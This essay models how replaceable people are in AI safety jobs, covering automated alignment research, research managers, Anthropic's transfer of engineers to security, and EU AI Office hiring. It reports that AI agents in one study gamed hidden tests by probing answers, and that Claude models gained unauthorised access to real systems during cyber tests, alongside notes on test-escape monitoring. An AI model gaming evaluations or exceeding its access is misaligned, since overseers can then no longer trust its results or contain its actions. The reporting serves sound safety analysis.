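This form of role specificity is unusual because the company pays hundreds of engineers to acquire the knowledge while they build products. Normally, few people would acquire knowledge that is of so little use elsewhere. Suppose that 300 of these engineers could do a particular safety job and 5%, or 15 people, would agree to move. A manager can ask them directly, so each might have a 20% chance of taking the job. If one of the 15 refuses, the empty-seat probability is $0.8^{14}$, or about 4%. With a delay of one month, and the earlier values of 0.9 for the substitute's output and 0.1 for colleagues' cover, the contribution is about 17% of two years' output. That is close to the contribution in the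 original large-pool job, even though almost nobody outside the company is eligible.

The estimate assumes that the company will release the engineers. If their product managers refuse, the position can stay empty even though many people at the company could fill it. An engineer whose manager does agree is then much harder to replace.

### Is AI ending the shortage?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, says there are too few human researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making models behave as intended. In the paper, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried to relieve the shortage by having Anthropic's Claude do some of the research.

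They chose the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which resembles humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. Methods are easy to score on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

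When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Anthropic's production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, some worked out the test answers by changing one guess at a time and watching the score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each one, five Claude agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the results. The agents could see their scores on three to five public tests, but Chen and colleagues kept another test hidden to check that the improvements were real. The top-scoring methods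 beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

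Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see how their ideas performed and then improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck makes it look somewhat better than it is. The strongest researchers, especially those at AI companies, might also have done better than these 28.

On deception, the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on whether we compare averages or best results. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six researchers' methods closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea. An organisation looking for a research leader wants the person with the best idea, who did far better than the human average.

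In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. In April, by contrast, Wen and colleagues had found that a team of agents did much better when each was given a different, loosely worded direction than when all the agents chose for themselves and converged on a few approaches. The August agents used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, and either change could explain the difference. Human direction seems to be becoming less necessary, at least for problems with a clear score.

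The employers MATS interviewed expected automation to make judgement more valuable. They had found that senior engineers used AI tools much better than juniors, because seniors noticed when the AI's code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and had to rewrite it later. Most of the technical organisations expected that within two years they would need more people who could start new lines of research, as AI took over the daily experiments. The people making these forecasts have an interest in them, because their own value depends on judgement. Anthropic also has an interest in the experimental results, because it sells the model that did so well.

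A more principled reason to expect judgement to stay scarce is that much alignment research has no clear score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research of this kind could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. A company could then believe it had made its next model safe when it had not. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to this kind of work. Someone also has to decide what the tests should measure, which Wen and colleagues think is becoming the main bottleneck. They are less sure that choosing good research directions takes special taste, and suggest that trying enough different ones might work as well.

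AI's effect on a senior researcher's contribution depends on how she uses the time it saves. Suppose she spends half the year on problems with a clear score and half on problems that need judgement, and produces 0.5 units from each. Without her, output would fall by 1 unit. If AI takes over the scored problems and she does only the same half-year of judgement work, output would fall by 0.5 units without her. If she spends the whole year on judgement work, the loss would be 1 unit again, provided there is enough of that work and she is equally good at it.

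AI is more likely to replace junior researchers than senior ones. MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. But juniors become supervisors by doing supervised work. Suppose one junior in four is ready to lead others after five years. A senior researcher with four juniors then trains an average of one new supervisor every five years, but only one every twenty years if she replaces three of the juniors with AI agents.

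## Managers and operations staff

AI safety organisations describe managers as some of the hardest people to hire, even though management skills are far more common outside the field than the ability to lead alignment research. Millions of people manage projects, budgets and staff for a living.

A research manager keeps other people's research on course. MATS's *Research Manager*, a notice for its own staff, lists tasks that include holding fellows to their plans, helping them present results and supporting mentors in managing people. Unlike the senior scientists who supervise research, research managers don't have to be excellent researchers. A head of operations handles contracts, payroll, recruitment and the systems a growing organisation needs. A programme lead runs a programme such as a fellowship or conference, and often helps choose who takes part. The executive director of a small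 organisation raises money, sets strategy and may also do some of the other jobs. People in the field call most of these roles "generalist", although a head of finance is as much a specialist as an engineer.

### How good is the evidence of a shortage?

In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates estimated in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and about seven fellowships for non-researchers would train around 300. They wrote that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may get hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet its core requirements. They drew on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

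The gap in training places is weaker evidence than it looks. By the same estimate, a few hundred people do non-research work in AI safety and a few thousand do research, so the number of places per existing job is roughly similar for both groups. Managers can also learn much of their work in other industries. The number of applicants who meet the requirements is more relevant, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. Topaz and colleagues also had a reason to stress the need, because their post announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. Its organisers are Kairos, which helps people enter the field, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. The first cohort had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*.

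*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) draws on about three years of posts on hiring and five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. It describes research managers and heads of operations as particularly scarce. Employers want experienced people who share their goals, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". The author also suspected a shortage of executives and founders, but found no solid data. The author had been in the field for four months and warned that much of the material came from a few organisations, including MATS.

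The third piece of evidence comes from two people who were trying to move into such jobs themselves. In 2026 they contacted about 20 AI safety organisations, held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. Most of the organisations worked on governance or on bringing people into the field, so this is weak evidence about technical research groups. Four participants said they hired most often through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the roles they filled each year were close to operations. But a leader of a small research organisation said that hiring for operations was no longer among its main problems, because it had found a suitable recruit through a referral.

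These three accounts aren't fully independent, because people behind two of them commented on a draft of the third, the synthesis. They still make it likely that many organisations struggle to fill these posts, but they don't show how many posts are empty or for how long. At least some funded posts are vacant. In 2026, Kairos reported that it had doubled in size in six months and was recruiting for ten roles.

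### Does the job require knowledge of AI safety?

An experienced manager from a logistics company may not know which research projects matter, who does good work or what funders expect. If the job depends on this knowledge, only people with experience in both management and AI safety are eligible.

Jobs vary widely in how much knowledge of the field they need. Topaz and colleagues distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running programmes. They think experienced outsiders can usually do hard operations without knowing the field, but that soft operations require enough knowledge to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

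Job notices vary similarly. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) requires "real taste about AI safety research", because the job involves judging mentors and deciding how many fellows each should have. MATS's *Community Manager (Berkeley)* encourages applications from people who are "very new to AI alignment". MATS's research manager notice accepts experienced team managers as one of several suitable profiles, but *Research Manager, AI Safety*, from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs fellowships in Massachusetts, requires experience of technical or governance research.

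Employers disagree about research managers. In the eight conversations, one participant argued that even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research. Another thought that a senior professional could learn enough in weeks and that seniority mattered more. Several participants said the same of generalist jobs as a whole, and one described a senior recruit with no AI safety experience who learned enough within weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A reader doubted this and suspected that people who say it have low standards, since newcomers rarely get the individual mentoring they would need.

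If outsiders can learn what they lack, the requirement mostly adds delay, and employers cause some of that delay themselves. One participant had joined a six-year-old organisation that kept no record of how it had made decisions, so they had to ask former staff. Any newcomer would take a long time to learn the job there, even one who knew a lot about AI.

### Do employers hire only people they trust?

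Employers may also turn down outsiders who could do the job because nobody the employer knows can vouch for them. Many more people are then eligible than the employer seriously considers, as with the senior researchers who lack a trusted reference.

Employers hiring managers worry about motives as well as ability. An executive makes many decisions that nobody checks, and one who cares more about growth or prestige than about safety could take an organisation in the wrong direction. Some participants therefore put commitment to the mission first, because they think a recruit can learn the rest. Others put professional skill first, because anyone who accepts the field's salaries and uncertain prospects has already shown some commitment. As a result, one organisation could reject a candidate whom another would accept.

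Employers can easily misjudge how much applicants care about AI risk, because those who don't know the field's vocabulary may sound unconvinced and those who do may sound more committed than they are. Generative AI has made this worse, because employers can no longer learn much from a well-written application and so rely even more on people they know.

A better argument for caution, from a former organiser of a small AI safety group, is that an employer who hires a manager with little grasp of the field's strategy may have to limit how far that person can rise. This matters much more for a head of operations who may become the next executive director than for an accountant who expects to remain an accountant.

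Some evidence suggests that employers overlook suitable outsiders. When the results of the eight conversations appeared, the organiser of a career bootcamp was surprised by the reported shortage of senior people, because the bootcamp already attracted many experienced professionals who wanted to change fields. The organiser asked for introductions to the employers. Readers of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also disputed its claim that there are "close to no pools" of outsiders with experience of building a field. The author told one of them that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common professional network and their job titles vary. Another reader objected that tens of thousands of people do this work in environmental, labour and other movements, and that many of their networks are on LinkedIn. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, has about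 four million members and chapters in every state. Both accounts imply that suitable people exist and that employers could find more of them by improving their search.

### Is the offer good enough?

Low pay can also make a common skill look rare. MATS has advertised research manager jobs in London at £50,000 to £85,000, for junior to expert applicants. The top of that range is the minimum Britain's AI Security Institute pays a level 4 engineer. An experienced manager in a large company might have to take a substantial pay cut to join an organisation that may depend on a few donors.

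Able people already in the field may also prefer research. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, technical jobs generally pay better than operations, and leading a small organisation often brings little extra reward for the added risk and responsibility. Most companies reward managers more, and people compete for those jobs.

If hundreds of people apply for these jobs, pay can't be the whole explanation, unless most of the applicants are juniors, for whom £50,000 is attractive. Employers could show whether this is so by publishing, for each vacancy, how many experienced managers applied, why any were rejected and how many declined an offer.

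The table lists the different predictions of the three explanations. An anonymous work test is a sample of the job that the employer marks without knowing who did it.

| Explanation | Eligible pool | Outsiders' results on an anonymous work test | Effect of higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field knowledge | Small until outsiders learn | Worse than insiders' where the task needs knowledge of the field | Few more qualified applicants |
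| Trust | Large, but employers consider few of them | Similar to insiders' | Little change in who gets hired |
| Pay and security | Small on current terms | Similar, but few experienced people take it | More experienced applicants and fewer declined offers |

The best test would be to hire some outsiders and compare them with insiders after a year. Many organisations already use work tests for operations jobs, so they could check the third column now. In finance, law and much of office management, trust and pay probably explain more of the difficulty than knowledge does. People who select mentors or decide which projects to drop do seem to need knowledge of the field.

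### What a good manager adds

The strongest evidence that managers change what their staff achieve comes from a multinational consumer goods company. Minni (2025), in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, studied the records of more than 200,000 office workers and 30,000 managers there over about ten years. She classed the 26.2% of managers who had reached their first management grade by age 30 as "high-flyers". This measure doesn't depend on how their later teams performed, so managers don't count as good merely because they were given good workers.

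The company regularly moved middle managers between teams to broaden their experience. Minni compared teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another. Both groups changed managers, so the disruption should cancel out. A team's earlier performance didn't predict which kind of manager it got, which suggests the company wasn't sending its best managers to teams that were already improving.

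Seven years later, workers who had gained a high-flyer manager earned 13% more than the comparison group, even though many had changed managers again. Among sales staff in 15 countries, performance had risen by about a third of a standard deviation after three years, so the high-flyers were not simply giving more generous raises. An earlier version of the paper, Minni (2024), put the pay gain at 30%, based on rises in salary grade.

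Workers under high-flyers also made 40% more sideways moves, for example from customer service to logistics. These moves accounted for about 64% of the pay gain. Minni concludes that good managers mostly help by finding out what people are good at and placing them in suitable jobs. Workers who later moved from a high-flyer to an ordinary manager kept the benefit.

A small AI safety organisation would probably gain less from moving staff into jobs that suit them better. The multinational had almost 1,000 different job titles at its lowest office grade, and the gains were larger where jobs were more varied. A non-profit with 14 staff has few other jobs to offer. Its manager could still notice that a mediocre researcher would make an excellent programme lead, perhaps at another organisation.

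Minni also didn't measure what happens when a team has no manager. Every team in her comparison had one, so her result is relevant to $s$, how much a substitute achieves compared with the candidate, but not to the harm done by leaving the job unfilled. Even $s$ can't be calculated without knowing how much the team would produce with no manager. Suppose a team produces 100 units with an ordinary manager and 113 with a good one. If it would produce 80 with none, the ordinary manager adds 20 and the good one 33, so $s$ is 0.61. If it would produce only 50 with none, they add 50 and 63, and $s$ is 0.79. Colleagues' pay fell after managers died in small German firms, which suggests that leaving the job unfilled does some harm, but doesn't show how much a team would produce without a manager.

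### A research manager for eight researchers

Suppose a research manager raises the output of each of eight researchers by 10% compared with having no manager. A year of her work is then worth 0.8 of a researcher's annual output. She already works in AI safety and would stay for two years.

If she declines and the employer considers only people from the field, suppose that 40 are eligible, including her. As in the earlier examples, each has a 2% chance of taking the job, so $q$ is $0.98^{39}$, or about 0.45. A substitute arrives after six months and does 90% as much, and colleagues cover a tenth of the work in the meantime. Her contribution is

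$$2 - \big[0.45 \times 2 \times 0.1 + 0.55\,(0.5 \times 0.1 + 1.5 \times 0.9)\big] = 1.14$$

years of a research manager's work, or 57% of her two years. For the eight researchers, this is worth 0.91 of a researcher's annual output.

Now suppose the employer also considers outsiders, and that enough would accept the job to make $q$ practically zero. The substitute still takes six months to arrive, then needs another six to learn the field. If he does nothing useful while learning, $d$ is one year and her contribution is

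$$2 - (1 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9) = 1.00$$

or 50%. The table adds two more favourable assumptions about the outsider.

| Who replaces her | Her contribution | In researchers' annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Someone from the field, if the employer finds one | 57% | 0.91 |
| An outsider who does nothing useful for six months | 50% | 0.80 |
| An outsider who works at half his later rate for six months | 41% | 0.66 |
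| An outsider who learns the field in four weeks | 33% | 0.53 |

Considering outsiders makes her much easier to replace if they can learn the job in weeks, but only slightly easier if they do nothing useful for the first six months, because that is a quarter of the job. The employers' disagreement about learning time therefore matters more here than the number of outsiders available. In a four-year job, an outsider who did nothing useful for the first six months would reduce her contribution to 30%.

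The employer's decision is easier. If she declines, an employer that considers only insiders gets an average of 0.86 years of a research manager's work, including what colleagues cover, compared with 1.00 if it hires the slowest outsider. Excluding outsiders would make sense only if they ended up doing less than about 76% as much as she would. An employer could reasonably fear this for an executive director, who can do serious damage, but it seems pessimistic for a research manager whose work others can check.

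Many organisations instead ask one of their own researchers to fill the post. Participants in the eight conversations described researchers who had become managers out of duty, not because the work suited them. The organisation still loses research to the shortage, even though the post is filled. Suppose one researcher on the team of eight becomes the manager and is 70% as effective as the candidate would be. The other seven each produce 7% more, so the team's output is 7.49 units a year, compared with 8 if it had no research manager. Promoting a researcher raises output only if the candidate would improve each person's work by more than about 20%.

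If the employer recruits openly, an outsider who gets the job is more replaceable than the insider, because another outsider could take his place. With the slowest learning time, he contributes 0.40 years of a research manager's work, or 0.32 of a researcher's annual output. If a former colleague's recommendation made him the only outsider the employer would consider, the figure rises to 0.43. AI safety gains his whole contribution, because he would otherwise have stayed at the logistics company. The insider contributes 0.91, but if she would have contributed 0.60 in another AI safety job, the field gains only 0.31 from her move.

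## Security engineers at an AI company: Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers

A company with thousands of employees can reassign far more people than a small non-profit, which may have to promote one of its few researchers if it can't find a manager. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If security specialists were irreplaceable, these engineers would have been of little use there.

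### Why Anthropic moved them

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the transfer. In early April the security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work where necessary. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. A new model, Claude Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and the company was using so many AI agents that its usual access controls no longer suited them. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

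The transfer began before Anthropic found, in late July, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Most of the teams had already met their criteria by then. But ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as one of the changes that followed Anthropic's disclosure of the incidents on 30 July.

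Anthropic had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026), and 5,300 by the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). If it grew steadily, it had about 3,300 in early April, so the 150 engineers were 4% to 5% of its staff. Some researchers also moved.

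Recruiting would have been much slower. If Anthropic had needed six and a half months to fill each position, the average in the German firms, the new engineers would have arrived in October.

### What a general engineer can take over

Anthropic lists the results of the whole effort but does not report who did which part, so the division of work in the table is a judgement based on the tasks.

| Result | What a reassigned engineer can do | What still needs a specialist |
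|---|---|---|
| Fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data | Find out who uses the access and remove the rest | Design a safe way to grant access in an emergency |
| Computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default | List the connections each service needs | Look for hidden routes out |
| Internal services that check each other's identity | Update each service | Design and protect the system that issues the identities |
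| Fewer old configurations and shared services | Move users to newer systems | Very little |
| Stronger isolation of running programs | Move programs into the new environments | Find ways to break out of them |
| Closer monitoring of individual machines | Install the software and collect the data | Recognise a skilled intruder in the data |

Most of the hours probably go to the work in the middle column. The engineers who built a service may do this work better than a newly hired specialist with ten years in security, because they already know which connections the service needs and the specialist would have to ask them.

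Anthropic was clearer about who did what in another project that spring. For about a month, it froze changes to the training environments where it rewards models for completing tasks. Its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the shared system, while the people who had built each environment tested and fixed it. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer. Extra people speed up testing and repairs, but they don't help much if reviewers misjudge which warnings matter.

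The security team also chose the goal and directed the effort. Suppose one specialist directs 15 reassigned engineers, and each achieves 20% more than they would without her. Her direction is then equivalent to three more engineers, in addition to her own work. So a transfer can make specialists easier to replace for routine work but harder to replace as planners.

### What the transfer cost and what it achieved

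If all 150 engineers were away for three months, Anthropic gave up about 38 person-years of product engineering. Product teams paused most new features, and the researchers who moved stopped working on training new models. Anthropic has not said how much this cost. It later warned in its stock market filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

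It is harder to tell how well the transfer worked. Anthropic set the criteria for ending it and judged whether teams had met them, but the August post doesn't list those criteria. It describes changes to the company's systems but doesn't show whether they made it harder for an attacker to get in. Simulated attacks before and after the transfer would have been a better test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed that auditors use such attacks to check how well AI companies protect their models, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

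Anthropic accepts that its spring work also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In July it reported three incidents, the first of which happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents, because they happened in an outside evaluator's system that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Specialists had directed the spring work, so the omission isn't evidence that product engineers were poor substitutes.

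Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the gap. By the end of August, it had built a system that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test and had moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments.

In November Anthropic moved people again. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff had already gone to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment, and that more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had raised its safety standards. The second transfer suggests that Anthropic found the method useful, but also that a lot of work remained after the first.

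Amodei also said that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that this was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If AI can find flaws easily, employers need fewer specialists to look for them and more ordinary engineers to fix them. The number doesn't measure how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

### Defending model weights against a state

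A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. The first should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal groups and insiders. The fourth should stop ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and the fifth, Security Level 5, should stop those agencies' highest-priority operations.

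The reassigned engineers' work is necessary at every security level, because even the most sophisticated attacker will use a forgotten account if there is one, but it isn't enough at the highest level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which turns Security Level 5 into detailed requirements, says the attackers at that level have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art", so a product engineer can't learn how to stop them from public courses and papers alone. Employers have to look for people who have faced such attackers before, and many of those people work for intelligence agencies. The US government's cyber-evaluation team may be competing for the same people.

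Some of the engineering is also very different from ordinary software work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for buildings that run trained models at Security Level 5. The design includes data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and communication rules that engineers have mathematically proved correct. It also specifies details down to individual circuits. Few people know all of these subjects, so an employer would need a team of specialists, and hiring one would do little to replace another.

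Employees are another security risk because they carry some of a company's research methods in their heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can give some of these methods away in a short conversation. Preventing this takes vetting and investigation as well as engineering. Companies also need to be careful with transfers, since each person who moves into a sensitive area could leak what they learn there. Anthropic was reducing the number of accounts with access to its weights while bringing more people into security, and those two aims can conflict.

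The *SL5 Standard* aims for this level of protection by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because organisations must plan these years ahead. Someone who started learning the work in 2026 and needed three years would qualify in 2029, the later of the two target years. Companies that wait until they need such people will have to hire them from each other.

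### Checking how AI chips are used

A related specialism is designing or checking hardware that shows how someone is using AI chips. If two governments agreed to limit the training of very large models, for example, each would want proof that the other was complying. A chip could help by keeping a record of its work that its owner can't alter, or by confirming its location.

The chip is hard to secure because the person with a reason to cheat has it, and can open it, interfere with its power supply or replace its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Engineers who make payment cards and games consoles have dealt with similar problems for years, so the basic skill isn't unique to AI. But few of them have worked on data-centre chips.

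Suppose, using invented numbers, 3,000 engineers know how to protect chips from their owners, 10% of them also know AI chips well, and 5% of those would accept a job at a non-profit. That leaves 15 people. If each has a 2% chance of taking the job, as in the earlier examples, the empty-seat probability is 75%. With a six-month delay, a substitute who does 90% as much, and colleagues who cover a tenth of the work, one of the 15 would contribute 75% of two years' output.

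If the employer also accepted people who didn't know AI chips, the pool would grow to 150 and the probability of an empty seat would fall to about 5%. The contribution would fall to 52%, even if the recruit did nothing useful during another six months of learning. The contribution therefore depends heavily on whether the employer strictly requires knowledge of AI chips.

Delay can be especially harmful in this work because engineers can't change a chip's circuits after manufacture. If a substitute arrives six months late and misses the design of the next chip, the real delay may be two years. The contribution would then be 90%, regardless of how many people were eligible.

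A company that makes AI chips is in a much better position than the non-profit because it already employs people who know the hardware and can ask them to move. AI companies can likewise recruit from their own engineering teams for safety work on production systems. Anthropic's product engineers would not have been much help with the hardware.

### The same vacancy at a large and a small employer

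After the incidents, Anthropic asked the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter rules. Under these rules, testers check that each test environment is sealed before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under supervision, and monitor it throughout. In a hypothetical case, a non-profit with 14 staff that runs such tests and a large AI company each have a vacancy for a security engineer, and the leading candidate turns down both jobs.

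The employers differ mainly in $r$, the share of the work that colleagues cover. Suppose a researcher at the non-profit spends all her time on security and does half as much as the candidate would. She also gives up safety research worth 45% of the candidate's output, so the net value of her cover is only 5% of that output. At the company, the engineers who step in mostly give up work on product features, so nearly all their cover counts for someone who cares only about safety.

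The company can probably also hire sooner, because it has recruiters and may be able to move a specialist from another team. The table shows the candidate's contribution over two years, assuming that the post has a 40% chance of staying empty and that a substitute would do 90% as much as the candidate.

| Situation | d (years) | r | Candidate's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | 0.67 | 0.05 | 61% |
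| Non-profit that hires in two months | 0.17 | 0.05 | 48% |
| Company that takes eight months to hire | 0.67 | 0.7 | 22% |
| Company that hires in two months | 0.17 | 0.7 | 19% |

For general security work, faster hiring makes a noticeable difference to the non-profit but hardly any to the company, whose product engineers are already doing most of the work. But if the job is to defend the weights against a state, those engineers can't do much of it, and $r$ might be 0.05 at the company too. The candidate would then contribute 48% if the company could find another specialist in two months, and 61% if it needed eight.

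The company's advantage also depends on how long its engineers stay. Most of the teams at Anthropic had met their criteria within about three months, but the table assumes that colleagues keep covering the work for as long as the post is empty. If they return to their products after three months and cover only 5% from then on, the candidate's contribution at the company rises from 19% to 42%. The true figure is probably in between, because engineers only have to remove an old system once, but someone has to watch for intruders every day.

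These percentages compare each job only with itself. At 19%, the candidate would do more good at the company only if a year of security work there were worth more than about three times as much as a year at the non-profit. At 42%, one and a half times as much would be enough. The work could easily be worth that much more if the company holds the weights of some of the most capable models in the world and the non-profit only tests those models.

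## Regulators, lawyers and auditors: posts created by law

A new law can create jobs that nobody has done before. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, so no lawyer in 2026 has long experience of enforcing it. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the right to use its powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

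The European Commission's AI Office, which opened in 2024, enforces the AI Act from Brussels. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that national authorities share this work and that a scientific panel of independent experts supports it.

### What the AI Office requires

In July 2026 the office invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts that it expected to fill during 2027. The table gives the conditions for the two main kinds of specialist, as listed in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026).

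| | Technology specialist | Legal officer |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | An EU member state | An EU member state |
| Languages | Thorough knowledge of one official EU language, satisfactory knowledge of a second | The same |
| Education | Suited to the post, with no particular subject named | A law degree |
| Experience | Expertise in a field such as model evaluation, security or AI hardware, with no minimum number of years | Two years with a master's degree or three with a bachelor's, in EU digital, competition or product safety law |
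| Knowledge of the other field | A legal background is an asset | Knowledge of the legal problems AI raises, but no technical skill |
| Contract | One year, renewable up to six years in total | The same |

Citizenship is required, as it is at the US government's testing centre. The language rule excludes few people, since someone like a Dutch engineer who works in English already meets it. It does exclude an Irish engineer who speaks only English.

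The Commission avoids asking for experience that nobody has. A lawyer can qualify with experience advising an online platform on EU digital law or investigating companies for a national competition authority, as long as the work included practical compliance checks or investigations. Thousands of European lawyers have probably done such work, and those who know related law can learn the AI Act fairly quickly.

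Other regulators recruit the same lawyers. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025) advertised about 60 posts in the same department to enforce the EU's law on online platforms, some of them for legal officers. These posts compete with the AI Office for recruits, but they also train future candidates, since two years of enforcing platform law would give many of these officers the experience the AI Office requires.

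Recruits must also pass a computer-based test, but they can apply before taking it, so the test does more to delay hiring than to raise the chance that a post stays empty. The 2027 budget is the larger uncertainty, because all 40 posts depend on it. The Commission also reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

The 2026 notices list no salaries. The Future of Life Institute's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024) put the pay for legal and policy officers at about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, or roughly €49,000 to €103,000 a year, with limited taxes. That is good pay for many lawyers, but an AI company can pay an engineer several times as much. The first contract also offers little security, since the European Commission's (2026) notice for a single legal officer sets a nine-month probation within the initial one-year contract.

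### Unfilled posts and unfunded posts

The EU AI Office has grown quickly. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were working on implementing the AI Act. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024), the European Commission expected the office to have about 140 staff by the end of 2025. By about September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 before the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

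The office added 40 people in nine months, but its senior technical posts were harder to fill. When Transformer published its article, the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Nine months is longer than the six and a half months that small German firms took, on average, to replace a worker who had died. The Commission may have filled both posts since.

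The people Transformer interviewed gave several explanations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, said that candidates took other jobs while waiting for the Commission to decide. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few AI experts are European nationals and that many of these move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris. At least two of the office's staff had left for Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire foreigners for many technical posts and pay them more than ordinary civil servants.

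Pressure to balance nationalities may shrink the pool further. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he knew of no formal rule but thought there was an implicit political wish for balance. His account fits the 2026 notice for a legal officer, which encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries but reserves no posts for them.

Claims that the EU AI Office is too small concern how many people it needs, rather than how many of its posts are vacant. Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people implementing the AI Act. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If an office needs 200 people, has money for 160 and employs 155, it is 45 people short but has only five vacancies. Another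 qualified applicant can help only with those five.

### One person with both skills, or a lawyer and an engineer

Someone leading investigations into companies that may have tested a model badly before releasing it would have to know which evaluation to demand, and judge whether the results are convincing and whether they amount to a breach of EU law.

Suppose 20 people have both skills and would accept the job. The other values are the same as for the research manager, so a substitute again arrives after six months and does 90% as much work. If one of the 20 declines, the chance of an empty seat is 68%, so by accepting she would contribute 71% of two years' output.

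The office could hire a lawyer and an engineer instead. It can easily find a lawyer, and suppose that 200 suitable engineers would accept. But the pair takes up two posts. If the two together do 1.5 times as much as she would, and the second post would otherwise have produced 0.6 times as much on other cases, the pair is worth

$$1.5 - 0.6 = 0.9$$

of her output. That is as good as the single substitute, and much easier to find.

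| If she declines | Chance of finding nobody suitable | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|
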